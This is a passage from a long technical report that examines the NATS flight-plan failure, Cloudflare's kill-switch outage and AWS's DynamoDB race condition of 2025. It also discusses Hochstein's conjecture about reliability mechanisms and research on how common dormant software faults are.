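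| What the software was looking for | Name | Result in the airline's original text |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to UK airspace | APSOV | Found |
| Exit from UK airspace | SITET | Not there |
| Next waypoint after the exit | ETRAT | Not there |
| Next waypoint after that | DVL (Deauville, France) | Found, but this DVL was Devil's Lake, North Dakota |

The three French-side names were missing because the plan, which NATS reproduces in its investigation report, gives that part of the route as an airway between the points GWC and LGL, without listing the waypoints in between. LGL came right after Deauville in the detailed list and appeared in the original text. If Deauville had had any other code, the software would apparently have moved on to LGL and processed the plan normally.

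More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a name with another. International standards reduce the risk of confusion by keeping such waypoints far apart, and these two were about 4,000 nautical miles from each other. A pilot is unlikely to mix them up, but the software compared only their names.

The software now had a flight that left the UK almost six hours before entering it. It detected the impossible order, raised a critical exception and put itself into maintenance mode, so that no wrong data would reach a controller. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped in the same way. The sequence took less than 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software.

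Restarting did not help. The messaging system that supplied the plans removed each one from its queue only after the planning software had finished with it, so the French Bee plan stayed at the front and stopped the software again each time engineers reconnected it. Restarting computers with CrowdStrike's faulty file had failed for much the same reason.

Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software handled about 800 in a busy hour. The system also held four hours of processed plans, but these became less accurate as flights changed their routes and times, so NATS began restricting traffic after about two and a half hours. An engineer qualified to do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS did not contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four hours. Its engineers estimate that within 30 minutes they found the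 solution, which was to move the plan into a separate queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

The CAA estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 of them had their flights cancelled, and 95,000 waited more than three hours. The panel puts the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

### What 15 million flight plans had shown

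The system had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without this problem occurring. NATS lists six conditions that a plan had to meet to cause it, including a duplicate name on each side of UK airspace and an exit point missing from the airline's text. NATS and Frequentis Comsoft both told the panel that they could not reasonably have found such a case before the system went live.

The record is less reassuring than it sounds, because NATS handles about three million plans a year. Suppose that one plan in five million, chosen at random, stops the system. The chance of getting through 15 million without a failure is then

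(1 − 1/5,000,000)^15,000,000 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

That is unlikely but possible, and such a fault would stop the system about every 20 months. Airlines fly similar routes every day, so real flight plans are not random draws, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

Also, not all of the 15 million plans went through the software that failed. In June 2024 a NATS engineer rebuilt the original 2018 version and gave it the French Bee plan. That version kept running because a separate check flagged the route as nonsensical, sent the plan to staff for manual handling and moved on to the next one. Frequentis Comsoft had rewritten this part of the software in 2021 for a change to Scottish airspace, and the new version left out the check. NATS had not known that the check existed, so it could not have noticed the loss. Cloudflare had lost its processor protection in a similar way.

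NATS maintains that the odds are still about one in 15 million, because the earlier versions never received such a plan either. That is a fair point about how rare the plans are, but only the plans since 2021, perhaps half of the total, tested the version without the check.

Before accepting the 2021 version, NATS ran more than 400,000 test plans through it, some with other combinations of duplicate names. If one plan in 15 million triggers the fault, 400,000 random plans have about a 2.6% chance of including one that does. Testing from the specification would have been a better way to find the fault. NATS had given the supplier a guide that described how to handle duplicate waypoints, but the supplier's programmers missed that step. A tester could have written a plan for each step in the guide, even if airlines would rarely file such a plan.

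### Why a second copy did not help

A backup is valuable because two units rarely break at the same time. Suppose that each unit's hardware fails on one flight in 1,000, and that the failures are independent. Both fail on one flight in a million. Now suppose that both units also share a software fault, which some condition triggers on one flight in 10,000. If p is the chance of a hardware failure in one unit and q is the chance of the trigger, the chance of losing both is

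q + (1 − q) × p² = 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101.

That is about one flight in 9,900, roughly a hundred times worse than before. A third copy would hardly help, because it would reduce p² to p³, or one in a billion, but leave q unchanged. Engineers call a failure that hits every copy at once a common mode failure. On Ariane 5, q was close to 1, since any normal flight would have triggered the fault.

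One remedy is software diversity, where a different team writes the backup's software. NATS uses it for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but not for flight plans, because of the cost of developing and checking a second program. Neither NATS nor its supplier knew of any air traffic service that used it for flight plans. The panel asked NATS to review its policy.

A backup program written by a second team might well have prevented the NATS failure, because the mistake was in the coding and that team could have followed the guide correctly. It is less clear that this would have prevented the Ariane 5 failure, because the specification left out the new trajectory and a second team could easily have made the same assumption about horizontal velocity.

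### Was it right to stop?

NATS defends the shutdown on safety grounds. Controllers rely on flight data to keep aircraft apart, and a wrong route could mislead them. Skipping the plan was also risky, because the aircraft was already in the air and would have reached UK airspace without controllers having its details. Later messages update earlier ones, so losing one can corrupt those that follow. NATS also told the panel that the software could not determine whether one plan was bad or many. On the day, UK airspace stayed open with about 25% fewer flights than forecast, and an analysis of radar and safety data found no safety incidents caused by the failure.

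The panel accepted that safety came first but still thought the system should have set the plan aside and continued. The discovery about the 2018 version, made after the panel had finished its main report, greatly strengthens its case. NATS had argued that the software could not pass the plan to staff because the error stopped it from completing its checks, but an earlier version of the system had passed the plan to staff despite the error. Staff could enter 60 plans an hour, so they could easily have handled one more.

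Stopping is easier to justify when the software cannot connect an error to a particular flight plan, since later plans might be wrong too. But this does not justify giving the backup the same plan that had just stopped the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this. Both it and NATS explained the omission by saying that the backup existed mainly to cover hardware failures. The backup on Ariane 5 had much the same purpose.

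A system can also stop safely only if it has a safe fallback. NATS could hold aircraft on the ground, so its shutdown cost money and ruined holidays but did not endanger anyone. Extra staff would have reduced the disruption, but NATS calculated that replacing 80% of the software's capacity would take about 200 more people and cost £10.75 million a year, and the panel agreed that this was not worthwhile. A rocket in flight has no such fallback, so Lions recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best estimates, even after an error. He also recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off and, more generally, running only the software needed during flight.

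In September 2023, NATS installed a correction that stops the software from searching back past the point where a flight enters the UK. This removes the known fault, but the regulator also wanted assurance that the system would keep running after unforeseen errors. The CAA (2026) closed the last two of the review's recommendations in June 2026. On 8 September 2026, another failure of flight data systems delayed, cancelled or diverted more than 2,000 flights. NATS (2026) attributes it to a software issue unrelated to the one in 2023. Airways' *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect* describes an old defect that could corrupt flight data only within a window of about one millisecond, so a test with the right data could have caught it only if the timing was also right.

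## How did a kill switch and an automatic repair system cause outages in 2025?

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare engineers applied a kill switch to a type of firewall rule they had never used it on before. The switch made the firewall skip the rule, but later code still tried to use its result, and websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic went down. Less than seven weeks earlier, the system that maintains the network addresses of Amazon's DynamoDB database had deleted every address for one region and then could not restore them. Both companies had built these mechanisms to make outages rarer or shorter.

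### Cloudflare: a skipped rule and a missing result

Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a serious weakness in React, a framework for building websites. Its firewall holds part of each request in memory while it checks for attacks, and engineers were raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, the default for sites built with the related framework Next.js. While releasing this change gradually, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. They turned the tool off, since nobody needed it at the time and it didn't affect customer traffic. To do this, they used Cloudflare's fast configuration channel, which reached every server within seconds.

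Each firewall rule, as Cloudflare explains in its postmortem, has a filter that selects some of the traffic and an action such as "block" or "log". A rule whose action is "execute" runs another set of rules. Cloudflare used an "execute" rule to try out new test rules before making them available to customers, and this was the rule that the engineers switched off. In simplified form, the firewall's code worked like this:

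```
result.action = rule.action
if nobody has switched this rule off:
    if rule.action == "execute":
        result.execute = run the other set of rules

later, when processing the results:
if result.action == "execute":
    result.execute.results = look up the results
```

Normally the first part creates `result.execute` and the second part adds the detailed results to it. When the kill switch is on, the first part correctly skips the rule, so it never creates `result.execute`. But the rule's action is still "execute", so the second part tries to use an object that doesn't exist. Lua, the language of the older firewall, then raises an error, and the visitor gets an error instead of the website. The second part should have checked whether the rule had run, as well as what its action was.

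| | Rule left on | Rule switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Action is "block" or "log" | Works | Works |
| Action is "execute" | Works | Error |

Cloudflare had used "execute" rules and the kill switch before, but never together. It had used the switch in several earlier incidents, and its engineers followed the written procedure for it on 5 December. The earlier uses were good evidence that the switch worked, but only on other kinds of rule. Cloudflare calls the fault a straightforward error that had existed "undetected for many years".

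This fault would have been unusually easy to find by testing combinations. Cloudflare names four actions, so eight tests would cover each one with the kill switch on and off. But someone would have had to see the kill switch as a setting to test, rather than as a tool for emergencies.

The outage began at 08:47 UTC and reached its full extent within a minute. Automatic alerts fired at 08:50, engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12, about 25 minutes after the outage began. The fault affected only websites that used both Cloudflare's older proxy software and its standard set of managed firewall rules. Almost every request to those sites failed, so a trial in one location would have exposed the fault almost immediately.

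Cloudflare could have turned the testing tool off gradually, because it was not harming customers and could have stayed on in most locations for another hour. A kill switch normally has to work everywhere at once, which is a reason not to stage it, but Cloudflare later acknowledged that it rarely needs near-instant changes. It has since introduced gradual configuration releases, which also work for control flags like this one.

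Customers served by the newer proxy, written in Rust, were unaffected. Rust makes programmers state when a value may be missing, and the compiler rejects code that uses such a value without handling that case. Programmers can still handle it badly. Cloudflare's longer outage on 18 November involved Rust code that stopped the program instead of handling an error.

In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage*, on the blog Surfing Complexity, Airbnb reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein warns against reading two large outages in 17 days as a sign of decline. His example is 12 plane crashes a year, spread at random. The chance of exactly one in each month is 12!/12^12, or about 0.005%, so almost every year has a month with at least two. The warning is fair, but it assumes the events are independent. Cloudflare's two outages both involved a configuration change that went everywhere at once,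 and the company already knew after the first that it needed to fix this.

### AWS: how an old plan emptied an address record

DynamoDB is a database run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and many other AWS services depend on it. To reach it, a program looks up DynamoDB's name in DNS, the internet's address book, and gets the address of a load balancer, which spreads requests across many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and software updates the DNS records whenever equipment fails or AWS adds capacity.

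AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two parts of this software. A Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers and the share of traffic each should receive. Workers called Enactors then copy the plan into Route 53, AWS's DNS service. AWS runs three Enactors that do the same work in separate groups of data centres, in case one fails.

In a talk at an AWS conference, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained that an Enactor has to obtain a lock before changing a record. If another Enactor holds the lock, the first one waits and tries again. He said AWS accepted that an Enactor might fall slightly behind, because a newer plan would soon replace whatever the delayed Enactor installed.

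On the night of 19 October, one Enactor failed to get the lock many times in a row, while the Planner kept producing new plans. The plan numbers below are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Plan in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A checks that plan 110 is newer than the plan in use, then waits for the lock | 109 |
| 2 | The other Enactors install newer plans, and Enactor B finishes installing plan 145 | 145 |
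| 3 | Enactor B starts a clean-up to delete very old plans, while Enactor A gets the lock and installs plan 110 | 110 |
| 4 | The clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old | None |
| 5 | Enactor C tries to install plan 146 and fails | None |

This is a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first. Enactor A checked the age of its plan only once, at the start, and by step 3 that check was out of date. Enactor B's clean-up removed a plan that should have been long out of use, which also removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

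Enactor A's installation of plan 110 and the clean-up would each have been harmless alone. If Enactor A had installed the plan after the clean-up, customers would have used slightly outdated addresses until the next update. If it had installed nothing, the clean-up would have deleted a plan that nobody was using.

The delay was unusual. If three Enactors compete for a lock and each is equally likely to win, a given Enactor has, very roughly, a 1.7% chance of losing ten times in a row ((2/3)^10) and a 0.03% chance of losing 20 times in a row ((2/3)^20). Even then, the delay causes a problem only if a clean-up happens at the same moment. But the system runs continuously in every AWS region, so unlikely sequences have many chances to occur.

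### Why the system could not repair itself

The empty record should have lasted only until an Enactor installed the next plan. Step 5 failed because of a rollback feature meant for emergencies. Each time an Enactor installed a plan, it also updated a rollback record to point to the previous plan, so that staff could quickly return to it. If either change failed, neither took effect. Because plan 110 had been deleted, the rollback record had nothing to point to. The code could not handle this, so the whole update failed, and so did every later one.

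DynamoDB's outage therefore involved two faults. The race condition emptied the record, and the fault in the update code extended the disruption to almost three hours. Howard thinks it would otherwise have been large but brief. The second fault resembles Cloudflare's because in both cases programmers had assumed that an object would exist, and it had never been missing before.

The staff's recovery tools also relied on a working Enactor. AWS had practised for the system ceasing to make progress, but not for the Enactors themselves failing. Hundreds of alarms went off in Howard's team alone, and the engineers took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. They also had to work with plans identified by long random codes, which are hard for tired people to compare at night.

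AWS identified the DNS problem at 12:38 a.m. Pacific time, 50 minutes after the outage began, and restored the records by hand at 2:25 a.m. Some customers waited up to 15 minutes longer because DNS systems temporarily store the result when a lookup finds no address for a name.

Afterwards the engineers built a formal model, a mathematical description that a computer can use to check every possible order of events. This suits race conditions, since an ordinary test might run a million times without hitting the wrong order, according to Howard. Using the model, they found that the original design had been correct. Small changes to the code over the years had introduced the race, so a model made at the start would have caught it only if somebody had kept comparing the model with the code. Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, helped compare the two in 2025. It found the differences that had caused the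 race, along with some deliberate simplifications in the model.

### How three hours became fourteen

The DynamoDB fault lasted less than three hours, but AWS dates the whole event from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day, about 14 and a half hours. A few customers of Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, waited until the morning of 21 October for it to recover.

| Service | Start (Pacific time) | End | What prolonged the trouble |
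|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m., 19 October | 2:40 a.m., 20 October | No Enactor could install a new plan |
| New EC2 servers | 11:48 p.m., 19 October | 1:50 p.m., 20 October | Backlogs of expired leases and network settings |
| Network load balancers | 5:30 a.m., 20 October | 2:09 p.m., 20 October | Health checks removed working equipment |
| Last Redshift clusters | 11:47 p.m., 19 October | 4:05 a.m., 21 October | Automatic replacements needed new EC2 servers |

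EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. Servers already running kept working, but customers had trouble starting new ones. A management program keeps a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. During the outage these leases expired. When DynamoDB recovered, the program tried to renew them all, but the queue was so long that requests timed out before it finished them, and it queued them again.

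Suppose, for illustration, that the program can renew 100 leases a minute and a request expires after five minutes. If 10,000 requests are waiting, only the first 500 can succeed, and the program may waste time on the expired ones behind them. AWS had no established procedure for this. After several attempts, engineers limited new work and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied the queues. The leases were back by 5:28 a.m., but clearing a second backlog, of network settings for new servers, took another five hours.

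That backlog then caused false failures in the health checks for AWS's network load balancers. A health check sends test requests to a machine and takes it out of service if it doesn't respond properly. New servers joined before their network settings had arrived, so checks failed even where the equipment was healthy. Machines went in and out of service, and automatic failover removed capacity that customers needed. Engineers stopped the connection errors at 9:36 a.m. by turning off automatic failover.

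Redshift's automation tried to replace servers whose credentials had expired, but it could not start the replacements, which left some databases unusable even after DynamoDB recovered. AWS's customer support site moved to another region but still locked out legitimate customers. Its designers had made it bypass an account-checking system if requests to that system failed, but they had not planned for the invalid replies that the system sent.

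The AWS outage also disrupted Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit. CU Boulder's *AWS down* (2025) cites Reuters, which called it the biggest internet disruption since the CrowdStrike outage. Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that some internet-connected mattresses stopped working properly and that the outage interrupted a Premier League football match.

One safety mechanism worked well. Howard's team could pause the DNS automation while leaving the existing records in place, and it had done this in every region by 5:38 a.m. The same race condition could have occurred in any region, but the other regions could run without DNS updates for a while. AWS had the corrected software running worldwide by 28 October.

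### Hochstein's argument

Hochstein had been collecting cases like these for years. In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (Surfing Complexity, 2017), he proposed that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to fix a smaller problem or "unexpected behavior of a subsystem whose primary purpose was to improve reliability".

His first three examples were all AWS outages. In 2012 a program that monitored the health of storage servers leaked memory. In 2015 healthy DynamoDB storage servers took themselves out of service. In 2017 staff investigating a slow billing system caused an outage of S3, AWS's file storage service. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024), he later added an OpenAI outage that followed the release of new monitoring software.

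The 2025 DynamoDB outage is perhaps Hochstein's best example. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five reliability mechanisms that contributed to it: the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. Hochstein thinks all five were good design decisions. The wait between attempts to get the lock is arguably a sixth. It helped one Enactor fall dangerously far behind, although Google's June 2025 outage had been made worse because Service Control lacked such waits.

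Hochstein's explanation uses Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems. According to Surfing Complexity's *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, a controller has to be more complex to handle more situations. For example, if engineers add a spare server in case the first one crashes, they also need a way to decide when to switch, and that decision can be wrong. Each mechanism prevents some failures but makes others possible, and the new ones are harder to foresee because they depend on how several mechanisms interact.

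The conjecture is hard to test because "reliable enough" has no numerical threshold and almost anything in a modern cloud service could count as a reliability mechanism. Google's quota check, for instance, protects its services from overload, but its main purpose may be to enforce limits on customer usage. Cloudflare's managed firewall rules protect websites from attackers, which is security rather than reliability. Depending on how broadly readers define "reliability mechanism", they could fit nearly every outage to the rule or exclude many of them. Hochstein also chose his examples from published accounts of large outages, which are a small and unrepresentative sample of all failures.

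Even if the conjecture is true, these mechanisms may still prevent far more outages than they cause. Suppose a service would have 100 outages a year without protection, and a new safety system prevents 95 of them but causes three of its own. The service now has eight outages a year, and the safety system causes about 38% of them. If engineers improve the system so that it prevents 99 outages and still causes three, its share rises to 75%, even though the total falls to four.

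Some of the pattern Hochstein noticed would therefore appear even if reliability mechanisms were excellent. Large services have spare machines to cover ordinary breakdowns, so the outages that reach the public are mostly ones the spares could not prevent. In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) studied 597 outages at 32 internet services to find out why they happened despite this redundancy.

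Hochstein favours keeping the mechanisms. After the Cloudflare outage, he called himself a "huge fan" of kill switches, because operators facing a surprise need as many ways as possible to change a system's behaviour. In *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems*, he told Stiefel that health checks and load balancers are like seat belts and airbags, which add complexity to a car but are worth it. He also compared them to an immune system, which protects the body but can attack it.

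### Outages that nobody reports

A defender of reliability mechanisms can also argue that public records are biased against them. Companies publish a postmortem when a kill switch fails, but when one stops a bad rule in two minutes, customers notice little and nobody outside the company hears about it. Gergely makes this point in *The Pulse* about releasing configuration in stages, which takes a lot of work and whose only visible benefit is an absence of incidents. Howard told his audience much the same about his own job, where customers don't see the fix that prevented a future outage. Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast* cites the psychologist Karl Weick, who in 1987 described reliability as a "dynamic non-event", something people have to keep producing even though it looks like nothing is happening.

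This is a good reason not to judge the mechanisms by their failures alone, but it doesn't show that their hidden benefits are large. Until they fail, a mechanism that has prevented 50 outages and one that has never done anything have the same public record.

Companies could often measure the benefits of these mechanisms better than they do. Cloudflare writes that it used its kill switch "on a number of occasions" in earlier incidents. If it published how many outages the switch had prevented and how long each might have lasted, readers could compare them with the 25-minute outage on 5 December. The estimates would be rough, since nobody knows how long an incident would have lasted without the switch. Benefits are harder to count for a mechanism such as AWS's lock, which the Enactors use constantly and which mainly makes the system easier for engineers to understand.

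Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps* suggests thinking of all such work as improving the odds of avoiding an incident. Engineers tend to treat a new mechanism as a complete answer to one class of problem and ask how many past incidents it would have prevented. They seldom estimate how many new incidents it might cause, which is much harder.

The two outages of 2025 also differ in how often the mechanism had run. Cloudflare used its kill switch only occasionally, and had never used it in the combination that failed. AWS's Enactors ran all day, but their fault appeared only after a rare order of events. *Crash-only software*, an approach described in *Paper Review* (2016), addresses the problem of rarely run code by making programs recover from every failure through a simple restart. Ordinary starts use the same recovery code, so engineers are more likely to notice its faults.

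Howard described a related choice for DynamoDB. AWS could send routine DNS changes through a slow, careful path and keep a fast path for emergencies. Most of the Planner's plans were for changes in capacity or traffic that could have waited for hours, and Howard said that the race would never have surfaced with fewer plans. But engineers would then rarely use the fast path and could not be sure that it would work in an emergency. Sending everything through one path keeps that path in constant use, but gives any race condition in it many more chances to occur.

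## What made these faults invisible, and how common are they?

These faults stayed invisible because the systems had either never run the faulty part or had run it only under conditions that could not expose the fault. Nobody knows how common such faults are. Researchers have found badly tested code behind a large share of serious failures, but most of their studies start from failures and so leave out the dormant paths that never cause one.

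| Outage | When the fault appeared | Trigger | Interval | What hid the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 29 May 2025 | A policy with blank fields, 12 June 2025 | 14 days | No policy used the new check |
| Cloudflare's firewall | Weeks before the outage, when engineers removed a safeguard | A slow firewall rule, 2 July 2019 | Weeks | The safeguard had no visible effect on a normal day |
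| Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 | 6 June 2025 | A new test location, 14 July 2025 | 38 days | The setting belonged to a service that was not live |
| Microsoft 365 | July 2026 | Maintenance, rerouted traffic and peak load together, 12 November 2026 | Over three months | Load tests concentrated on older servers |
| CrowdStrike | 28 February 2024 | A rule with a real criterion in the 21st field, 19 July 2024 | 142 days | Earlier rules had a wildcard in that field |
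| NATS | 2021, when a rewrite left out a check | A flight plan with a duplicate waypoint name, 28 August 2023 | About two years | Very few plans met all the conditions |
| Knight Capital | 2005 | Retail orders with a reused flag, 1 August 2012 | Seven years | No orders used the retired routine |
| Cloudflare's kill switch | Date unknown | First use on an "execute" rule, 5 December 2025 | "Many years" | Engineers had used the switch only on other rules |
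| AWS DynamoDB | Date unknown | A delayed update and a clean-up at the same moment, 19 October 2025 | Unknown | The order of events was rare |
| Ariane 5 | During development | A normal flight, 4 June 1996 | Until the first flight | No test combined the real unit with the new trajectory |

How long a fault stayed dormant depends partly on which mistake counts as the fault. Knight's outage came nine years after the firm retired Power Peg, seven years after programmers broke its counting function, and five days after Knight began installing code that reused its flag. The interval also depends on luck. Google's fault stayed dormant for two weeks because no policy used the new check until then. If the first such policy had arrived in 2035, the same fault would have stayed dormant for years and seemed like a problem with old, forgotten code.

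### Why nobody noticed

At Google, at Knight and in the 1.1.1.1 outage, the trigger did not exist until shortly before the failure, so monitoring had nothing to detect.

A harmless value can be more misleading because the faulty part then seems to have a record of success, as happened with CrowdStrike's wildcards and Ariane 4's low horizontal speed. Automated checks of settings have a similar weakness. Sun and colleagues point out that existing tools checked only the values, so they missed changes that made the code fail.

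A check can also miss a fault by relying on the same wrong assumption that caused the fault, as CrowdStrike's validator did. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a smaller case in a personal assistant built on language models. One program looked for a file in three places, but the installation had put it in a fourth, so the program ran without its usual filter for five days. Its tests passed because the programmers had also assumed the wrong location when they laid out the test files.

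In other cases there was a signal, but nobody treated it as an alarm. Knight's 97 e-mails and the early server failures at Microsoft are examples. Wu's program logged that it was running without the filter, but nobody read the entry.

Allspaw objected to blaming Knight for the e-mails because warnings are easier to recognise afterwards, and some evidence from other systems supports his reasoning. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 failures in five widely used data systems. In 76% of them, the software had printed an explicit error message about the failure. But when they reproduced 73 of the failures, the median failure generated 824 log messages, even with the smallest workload that would trigger it. Someone who doesn't yet know the cause has little reason to pick out the right line in such a log.

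Tests can also lack the load or hardware that exposes a fault, as Microsoft's did. This seems to be less common than it sounds. Yuan and colleagues found that 98% of the failures they studied could occur on three machines or fewer, and that programmers could reproduce 77% with a unit test, which runs a small part of a program on its own. Only four of the 198 failures involved the kind of queue for a lock that brought down Microsoft's servers. However, a failure is much easier to reproduce on a small system once somebody knows which events caused it.

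The AWS and NATS faults don't fit any of these descriptions well. Their triggers could have occurred on any day, and the faults stayed hidden mainly because several ordinary things had to coincide. That is typical of the failures Yuan and colleagues studied. About 77% required more than one event, and the order of events mattered in 88% of those.

### What studies of many failures have found

Yuan and colleagues randomly sampled public problem reports from users and programmers of Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis, which all store or process large amounts of data. They kept only serious failures reported in 2010 or later, and two people examined each one separately. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost data or normal access.

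Programs of this kind contain handlers for many errors that need not stop the service, such as a lost connection to one machine. A handler dealt with such an error incorrectly in 92% of the catastrophic failures, but in only 25% of the others. About 54% of the failures with a bad handler were catastrophic, compared with about 3% of the rest.

Part of the gap is expected, since spare machines keep most ordinary breakdowns from becoming catastrophic. In one MapReduce failure, the programmers had left only a log message and a "TODO" comment in the handler for a rare restart. When the restart happened, a user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to stop the stuck programs.

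Some error handlers run often, because machines lose connections all the time, so a faulty handler is not always a dormant path. The closest match to dormant code is a group of 11 of the 48 catastrophic failures (23%). In these, the faulty lines were certain to fail whenever they ran, so a single test of each line would have exposed the fault. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, at about 13% to 37%, and 21 of the 48 failures came from HBase.

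Configuration changes helped trigger 23% of the 198 failures in the study. In about 70% of those cases, the new setting was valid and turned on a feature that Yuan and colleagues say may have been rarely used. If so, up to about 16% of all the failures involved correctly turning on a rarely used feature. The researchers did not check how old the faulty code was, and some of it may have been new.

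Xu and colleagues examined 182 reliability settings to find weaknesses before they caused harm. They found that 37 (20.3%) could hold a mistake that would not show up when the program started. They confirmed each one by entering a wrong value, starting the program and creating the situation that used the setting. For example, they shut down the main server in HDFS to see whether the spare would take over. Developers confirmed or fixed 11 of the 37.

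The 20.3% figure is closer to a count of dormant paths than any count of outages is, because it includes settings that had never caused trouble. But it is the share of settings that could hide a mistake, and the share that actually contain one is presumably much smaller. Xu and colleagues also chose settings for features such as error handling and recovery, where they expected the problem to be worst.

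Gunawi and colleagues studied a much broader sample of 597 outages between 2009 and 2015, using 1,247 news stories and postmortems. They could find no cause for 355 of the outages. Upgrades were the most common cause among the rest, making up 16% of all causes named, followed by network problems and software bugs at 15% each and configuration at 10%. Because one outage can have several causes, upgrades contributed to a larger share of the outages with a known cause, 54 of 242, or about 22%.

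None of their categories records whether the faulty code or setting had been dormant. A bug that appeared on a leap day is listed under "bugs". An outage that occurred because a service added capacity without raising a safety mechanism's limit to match is listed under "configuration". Another, in which an operator mistakenly switched on a setting for one kind of storage after it had been tested on another, is listed under human error. Dormant paths are probably spread across several categories, so readers cannot count them from the published totals.

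Newer research has much the same gap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from Ghosh and colleagues (2022), who attributed 27.0% of severe incidents at a large cloud service to code bugs and 12.5% to configuration bugs. Either group could include faults that had been present for years. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, found 11 studies of real failures, which identified slow diagnosis, complex dependencies, faulty automation and accumulated design problems. The review warns that results from different studies are not comparable.

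Wu's study is the most useful of the recent ones because it records how long each failure went unnoticed. It covers 22 silent failures between April and June 2026, during which every automated indicator looked healthy. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, yet people discovered about 70% of the failures by looking at the system's output. Wu also found that 67 of the checks had been running empty commands for months.

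The intervals in the table end when the failure begins, while most of Wu's silent periods come afterwards, so the two measure different things. The longest-lasting problems in Wu's system were in the untested connections between components, much like the mismatch between CrowdStrike's rules and its sensor. But Wu designed and operated the only system studied, and classified its incidents with the AI assistant that had helped build it. The study also included only silent incidents, so it cannot show what share of all failures are silent.

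### Which failures reach the record

Most public knowledge of outages comes from companies that chose to explain them. According to Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019), cloud providers are occasionally very open about their outages, but more often they say little or nothing, and some do not admit to them. The institute thought mandatory reporting was unlikely. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) contrasts cloud services with cars, noting that official bodies in the United States evaluate car safety.

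Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem when they collected incident reports for *CloudIR-Bench*, which tests whether AI models can identify causes. They considered nine cloud systems and rejected three because most of their reports gave too little detail. They also left out AWS, which writes thorough reports but had published only 17. Many reports from the remaining five contained little more than a statement that the incident was over. The final collection has 950 reports, 429 of them from one company, Atlassian.

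An outage report can name a cause without showing whether a dormant path was involved. Tran and colleagues give the example of a Gmail outage of just over an hour in April 2022, which Google attributed to a configuration change that affected how Gmail managed traffic. That explanation doesn't establish whether the new setting was wrong, or was correct and exposed an old fault in the code.

Openness also makes some companies look worse than others. Cloudflare accounts for three of the ten outages in the table, which probably reflects its habit of publishing detailed postmortems more than the quality of its software. Gunawi and colleagues recorded 23 outages a year at one social network, far more than at any other service, mostly because the company announced them itself.

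The selection probably favours dormant paths as well. A postmortem about a strange fault that survived for seven years is more interesting to write and read than one about an overloaded server. Companies may also prefer an explanation that makes the outage sound hard to foresee. Published accounts provide no good way to measure either effect.

### Nearly every fault is dormant at first

The delay between mistake and failure in these outages is not unusual. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 Linux kernel bugs. Qu measured the time from the change that introduced each bug to the change that fixed it, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average*. The average was 2.1 years and the longest 20.7. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* gives a median of only 0.7 years, so a minority of very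 old bugs raised the average.

Seven of the ten outages in the table have a known or approximate interval, and five of those intervals are shorter than the kernel median of about eight months, so most of these faults were fairly young by that standard. The comparison is rough because programmers may fix a kernel bug before it harms anyone. Qu's figures are also probably too low, because the data end in January 2026 and include a bug introduced in 2024 only if somebody fixed it within about two years.

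Other faults are never recorded. According to Shape of Code's *lifetime of coding mistakes in the linux kernel* (2025), when programmers remove code in a later version, any mistakes in it disappear too. Another Shape of Code post notes that people report faults in the code they run. Counts of reported faults are therefore least reliable for dormant paths.

### The missing base rate

To show that dormant paths are especially dangerous, somebody would need to know how many of them there are. Let D be the number of dormant paths in a company's systems and R the number of paths that run regularly. Let d and r be the number of outages that each kind causes over the same period. A dormant path is more likely to cause an outage than a regularly used one only if

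d / D > r / R.

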